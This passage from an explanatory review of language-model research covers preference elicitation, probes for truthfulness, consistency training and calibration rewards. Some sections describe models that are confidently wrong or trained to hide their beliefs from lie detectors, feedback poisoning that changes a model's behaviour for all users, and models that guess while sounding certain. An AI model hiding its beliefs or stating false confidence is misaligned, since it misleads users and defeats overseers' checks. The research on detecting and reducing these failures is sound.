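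The tie on moral reasoning is weak evidence about moral views in general, since the task concerned only one kind of theft, and Li and colleagues call it very simplistic. They do not endorse aligning models with every preference a person might have, and suggest that systems making decisions for the public may need limits on who can specify moral judgments. They also warn that, with GATE, a few answers can sometimes reveal much more than a person meant to share, and a user who has just talked with a model may trust its predictions too much. Nobody has yet established whether either risk is greater with GATE than with ordinary prompting.

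The results depend partly on the model. On articles, Mixtral, an open model, asked questions and made predictions about as well as GPT-4, but it tended to fixate on one topic. After a user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read articles on how running builds resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness". When GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, made predictions from the same transcripts as GPT-4, its results were similar for articles and bread but weaker for email addresses. It took users' mistaken answers more literally than GPT-4 did.

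### Choosing the most informative question

In GATE, only an instruction in the prompt tells the model to ask informative questions, and nothing checks whether it does. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, a team that again included Li, Tamkin and Andreas, replaced the instruction with a calculation. Their system, OPEN, assumes that a person's liking for an article is a weighted sum of its features. If θ is the list of weights and φ(*x*) the list of features of article *x*, the probability that the person prefers article *a* to article *b* is

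P(*a* over *b*) = σ(θ · φ(*a*) − θ · φ(*b*))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The system does not know θ, so it keeps a large collection of guesses, which Handa and colleagues call personas. It works as follows.

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them. The starting guesses vary more widely for the features it ranks higher.
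2. A program considers every question that compares two options with two features each, which makes 990 different pairs, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
3. GPT-4 turns the selected pair into an ordinary question with two sample headlines.
4. After the user chooses, the program gives more weight to personas that predicted the choice and draws new personas around them. It then returns to step 2.

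The information gain of a question *q* with answer *y* is the drop in uncertainty about θ, measured as entropy *H*. Since the answer is unknown in advance, the program averages over the possible answers:

EIG(*q*) = *H*[θ] − E_y *H*[θ | *y*, *q*]

An unpredictable answer isn't enough for a high score. If half of the personas strongly prefer science and the other half strongly prefer sports, a choice between the two eliminates about half of them. If every persona is indifferent between the options, the answer is just as hard to predict but eliminates no personas.

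Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with 39 to 48 people per condition, who each answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's statistical model predicted these choices more accurately from answers to OPEN's questions than from answers to comparisons that GPT-4 had written without the calculation. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was still essential for wording the questions, because users were much worse at expressing their preferences when they had to interpret the raw feature lists themselves.

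When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison. OPEN performed best overall only with its own predictor, which cannot use free-text answers, so its result does not show that calculated comparisons are better than open-ended questions. Some users still complained about GPT-4's open-ended questions. One said the chatbot ignored parts of the answers "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept repeating the same question.

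Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Like the email experiment, this suggests that people can't simply report what they want. OPEN's test covered only news articles. It also used a fixed list of features, so it would miss any preference about a feature GPT-4 had not listed at the start.

Later work supports dividing the task between a language model and a statistical model. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) adapts OPEN's starting step to rental housing, where features such as rent and floor area are continuous. When a language model interviewed a user and set the weights itself, the results were worse than with fixed default weights. When it only ranked the features and a program drew random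 weights that fit the ranking, accuracy on pairs of homes was 25% better. The users in this test were simulated.

### Learning to ask in Battleship

A person's preferences are hard to observe, so it is difficult to measure how good a question was. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, a 2025 study by Grand, Pepe, Andreas and others at MIT and Harvard, avoided this problem by using a version of Battleship. A Captain tries to sink hidden ships on an 8×8 board with at most 40 shots and may ask up to 15 questions. A Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers only yes or no. Grand and colleagues first recorded 126 games between 42 people and then had language models play.

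Their program translates each question into a short piece of Python code and runs it on many boards that fit what the Captain knows so far. This gives *p*, the probability of a "yes". If the Spotter answers wrongly with probability ε, the expected information gain is

EIG = *H*(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − *H*(ε)

With ε = 0.1, the value they used, a question that splits the possible boards evenly has the maximum expected information gain, 0.531 bits. The gain is about 0.21 bits for a question whose answer is "yes" on 90% of the boards, and zero for one whose answer is already certain.

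Grand and colleagues added three calculations to the models. The first has the model propose up to ten questions and picks the one with the highest gain. The second picks the square most likely to contain a ship, and the Captain fires there. The third determines whether to ask or shoot by comparing the best shot's chance of a hit now with the best chance expected after an answer, discounted by 5%. If the best shot has a 40% chance of a hit and a question would raise this to 50%, the Captain asks, because 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%, which is more than 40%.

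Without help, Meta's small Llama-4-Scout used 18.5% of its questions to ask about things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o used 14.6%. Picking the best of ten questions cut these shares to 0.2% and 1.2%. Across models, this method raised the average information gained per question by up to 0.227 bits, to as much as 94.2% of the maximum.

Better questions alone raised the two models' targeting scores by less than 0.03. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of the shots with the share of ship squares hit. The models were getting more information but not using it to aim. With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. On matched boards, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The question and shot calculations also raised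 success rates in the game *Guess Who?*, from 30.0% to 72.4% for Llama-4-Scout and from 61.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o.

GPT-5 scored 0.716 unaided and did not gain significantly from the question and shot calculations. Grand and colleagues suggest it may already do something equivalent internally. Like the human players, it asked only about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The weaker models asked nearly all 15 and tended to use them up early.

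The method must generate every plausible state of the world, which is easy for a Battleship board but hard for a person's wishes. People may also form a preference only when a question makes them think about it, whereas a board has a definite state before anyone asks. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, avoids listing possible states by training a language model to simulate how someone would answer future questions. The system then asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty about those answers. This approach outperformed its baselines in opinion polling, student assessment and the game of twenty questions.

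### Newer models and real requests

Asking good questions is a different skill from choosing to ask any. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) reports that clarifying questions are still rare in practice despite years of research on them.

When models have to ask, how well they choose a question depends heavily on the subject. *QuestBench* (2025) tested whether a model could pick the one question that would supply the information missing from a reasoning problem. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in more than 90% of grade-school math problems but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

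Learning a person's preferences takes more than finding a single missing fact. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 leading models on questions from users with invented personalities, whose preferences the models had to discover. When the models made a simple attempt to personalize their answers, the result fit the user's preferences worse than a generic answer in 29.0% of cases. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), an assistant could ask one question per turn before giving advice on subjects such as travel or personal finance. As the number of hidden preferences rose from one to three, the assistant generally succeeded less often, and conversations grew longer.

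Developers can train models to ask better questions rather than prompting them to do so. In Dou and Liu's (2026) *TO-GATE*, a model holds ten conversations with a simulated user about each task. A program then finds the conversations that make an ideal answer most and least likely, and training moves the model toward the first and away from the second. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods, but language models both played the users and judged the final answers. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulation predicted which methods would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments. Researchers therefore still need to test gains like these with real people, especially on questions about values.

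A system could also infer what people want from their past behavior instead of asking. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 that had to infer unstated preferences from earlier conversations were right only 40% to 55% of the time. Models in general did worse when a user's preferences went against stereotype or changed over time, which is when a direct question would help most. Training on users' ratings of answers carries a different risk. Andreas's group showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that people can abuse such feedback to change how a model behaves for everyone else.

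## Truthfulness, consistency and stated confidence

An assistant that has worked out what a user wants still has to give true answers and indicate when it may be wrong. Researchers can check whether a model treats a statement as true by querying it and comparing the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false", or by training a linear probe on its hidden representations. The two methods sometimes disagree. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", one model gave a high probability to "yes", while a probe of that model favored "no". Some researchers had compared such cases to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which Andreas co-wrote, examined whether the comparison fits.

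### When a probe contradicts the answer

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement.

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model's answers are more accurate on some questions and the probe is more accurate on others.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, because they do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.

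They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The table gives GPT-J's accuracy.

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors and GPT-J's direct answers were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template per experiment and think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results substantially, so many of the "deception" cases may come from a poorly worded question.

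Most of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When the probe gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, whereas the model's own probabilities were reasonably accurate only on SciQ. Unlike the model, the probe had also learned from labeled examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, querying it was 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ.

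The two methods fail on different questions, so a weighted average of their probabilities can outperform both. It did so in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains on SciQ.

### Whether probes detect truth

All of this assumes that the probe responds to truth and not to something that usually accompanies it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested that assumption with negated statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes of Meta's LLaMA-30B classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". After they added the original scientific statements and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements was still only 53% to 60%.

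More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper one would remain. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with certainty, and the true statements in any such collection also share other properties. A probe could score just as well by detecting whether a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify online or written in the style of Wikipedia. On disputed questions, where a lie detector would be most useful, a statement can have these properties without being true.

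Their second argument applies even to a perfectly accurate probe, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Suppose someone forecasts stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views, but they don't express what he believes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure on negation to the models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, but the pattern suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Probes trained on simple statements also helped to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted about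 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers.

The study answers the first objection better than the second. Bao and colleagues did not test whether the models use the direction the probes found, and they acknowledge that this direction may reflect a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief.

Andreas's argument that beliefs belong to the writer a model is simulating, and not to the model as a whole, matters for detecting lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when they had to separate true from false answers by the same character, as one would expect if Andreas is right. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney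 (2026) found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But the probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hide what they believed. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

### Training on what follows

A model's answers are coherent if they do not contradict one another or what follows from them. Checking coherence requires no answer key, and language models are often better at judging how two statements relate than at judging whether either one is true. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still work it out when told that he lived from 1889 to 1977. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to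 produce training data in four steps.

1. Start with a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write statements that follow from the seed and others that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true. A program then considers every way of labeling the statements true or false, discards those in which a true seed has a false implication or a true contradiction, and picks the most probable of the rest.
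4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

An invented example shows how this can correct an error and how it can reinforce one. The seed is "The Sahara is the largest desert on Earth", which is false, because Antarctica is a larger desert. Two models assign these probabilities:

| Statement | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed: the Sahara is the largest desert | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Implication: the largest desert is in Africa | 0.3 | 0.7 |
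| Contradiction: Antarctica is the largest desert | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false. For Model 1, this labeling scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. Labeling the seed and the implication false and the contradiction true scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, so the program rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a 0.6 probability of being true. For Model 2, accepting the seed scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392, and the best alternative scores only 0.098. Model 2 then trains on statements that are consistent with one another but wrong about the Sahara.

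In practice, the corrections outweighed the reinforced errors. Llama-2-7B's accuracy at judging CREAK claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5% with seeds it had generated itself and no outside labels. Accuracy reached only 77.5% when Akyürek and colleagues left out the consistency check in step 3. They also tested pairs of claims that cannot both be true, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The model labeled both claims true in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4%, and judged both correctly in 49.6%, up from 36.8%.

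One variant shows that in real data, too, a model can contradict itself less often without becoming more accurate. After training on seeds alone, the model called both claims true in 20.4% of pairs. Adding only contradictions cut this to 12.0%, but the share of pairs judged correctly stayed at 47.6%.

Deductive closure training can also help a model absorb new facts. A model trained on sentences like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often cannot say who Karen Lawrence's child is. Models answered 2.2% of such reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after deductive closure training. The gain was smaller when the facts linked people to descriptions, from 10.7% to 15.7%. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to make a model generate consistent misinformation.

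### Agreement between generating and judging

A model can contradict itself even on a single question, generating one answer and then rating a different one as correct when asked to judge the options. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats these two modes as players, a generator and a discriminator, that must learn to cooperate.

1. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result.
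2. The generator picks one of the candidate answers as a signal.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Agreement alone would be a poor goal. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can score perfectly by using "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect". Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. Each player maximizes

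(chance of a right guess) − λ · *D*(new probabilities, original probabilities)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A program adjusts both players over 5,000 rounds and then ranks the answers by the final probabilities. The model itself needs no further training. The penalty rules out arbitrary agreements, but if both modes favor Nairobi at the start, the game gives them no reason to change.

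On a set of difficult grade-school science questions, the game raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 47.3% to 58.3%, above the 56.0% of LLaMA-65B, a model about nine times its size. Most of that gain came from a step before the two players began seeking agreement, in which the program rescales the generator's probabilities by comparing how likely each answer is when the model is prompted for a correct answer and when it is prompted for an incorrect one. This step alone raised accuracy to 56.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, LLaMA-7B scored 39.9% with the game and 40.4% when it judged each option without it. The game was most useful when Jacob and colleagues did not know in advance whether generating or judging answers would work better, because its results were usually close to or above those of the better method.

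### Why models guess

Both methods make answers agree, but neither teaches a model to express doubt, and common training methods can even discourage it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and is trained to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore gets 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as an answer the model has good grounds for.

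Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes how uncertain the answer is, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It penalizes both confident errors and correct answers given with low confidence.

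Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of only 0.20. For any chance *p* of being right, multiplying out the squares gives an average reward of

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Both parts of the guarantee that Damani and colleagues prove follow from the formula. The second term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. With that confidence, the reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

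Some similar rewards lack this second part. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness does not always remove this incentive. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns about −0.07 on average, while a wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0. Combining the correctness reward with the Brier score avoids this problem because the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

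### Accuracy and calibration in practice

The guarantee describes the best possible behavior under the reward, which training may not reach. To see how close a model gets, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

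The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error. To compute this error, answers are sorted into ten groups by stated confidence. The error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups given more weight. A lower error is better. The "separate classifier" is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, error |
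|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated nearly full confidence in everything, because its accuracy (63%) and calibration error (37 points) on HotpotQA add up to 100%, as they do on the other datasets. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, it cut the error by more than half compared with the correctness reward, to 21 points, which is still large.

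A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could achieve an error of zero by always stating 62% confidence. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24, and RLCR's was only a little better, at 0.21. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen correct answer from RLCR had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. The figure was 68% on the other datasets, and chance is 50%. RLCR's stated confidence is therefore informative, but far from reliable for filtering out wrong answers.

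Training on mathematics gave a similar but less clear result. RLCR matched the correctness reward's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, the same as a separate classifier. On other subjects, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.9% against 52.5%. In a variant, the model first learned to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This lowered the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

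The new reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

Stated confidence can also make answers more accurate. Sampling several answers to a question and weighting each vote by its confidence produces the right answer more often than a simple majority vote. The same samples can be used to test coherence, since the confidence in mutually exclusive answers should not add up to more than 1. The RLCR-trained model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-trained model's, so the RLCR-trained model was still sometimes confident in contradictory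 answers.

Andreas presented coherence and calibration as parts of one program in a talk at Harvard in October 2025. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Belief, Uncertainty, and Truth in Language Models* (2025), the aim is to build models that "not only model the world but also model themselves". Stating confidence accurately is a limited form of self-modeling, because a model must predict its own errors but need not describe the computation behind them, as it must in the group's work on self-explanation. The talk also raised the question of what standards policymakers should set for how models express doubt.

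### Guessing in late 2026

Guessing remained common in some of the strongest models a year later. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a model with the same rate that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 16.

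Some newer models guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the gains of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in September partly to fewer hallucinations, the firm's term for such guesses. But hallucination rates do not necessarily fall as models improve. Argon's more capable successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first in October on AA-Omniscience, the test behind the 59% figure (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026).

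These tests do not evaluate the group's method, and RLCR alone might not lower a model's score on them. Under its reward, a model that gives an answer with a 10% chance of being right, and states that chance, earns 0.01 on average, while declining to answer earns at most 0. The model therefore still does best by answering every question, but the reward now encourages it to label guesses as guesses. To reduce the number of guesses users see, a developer would also have to withhold answers whose stated confidence falls below a chosen threshold.
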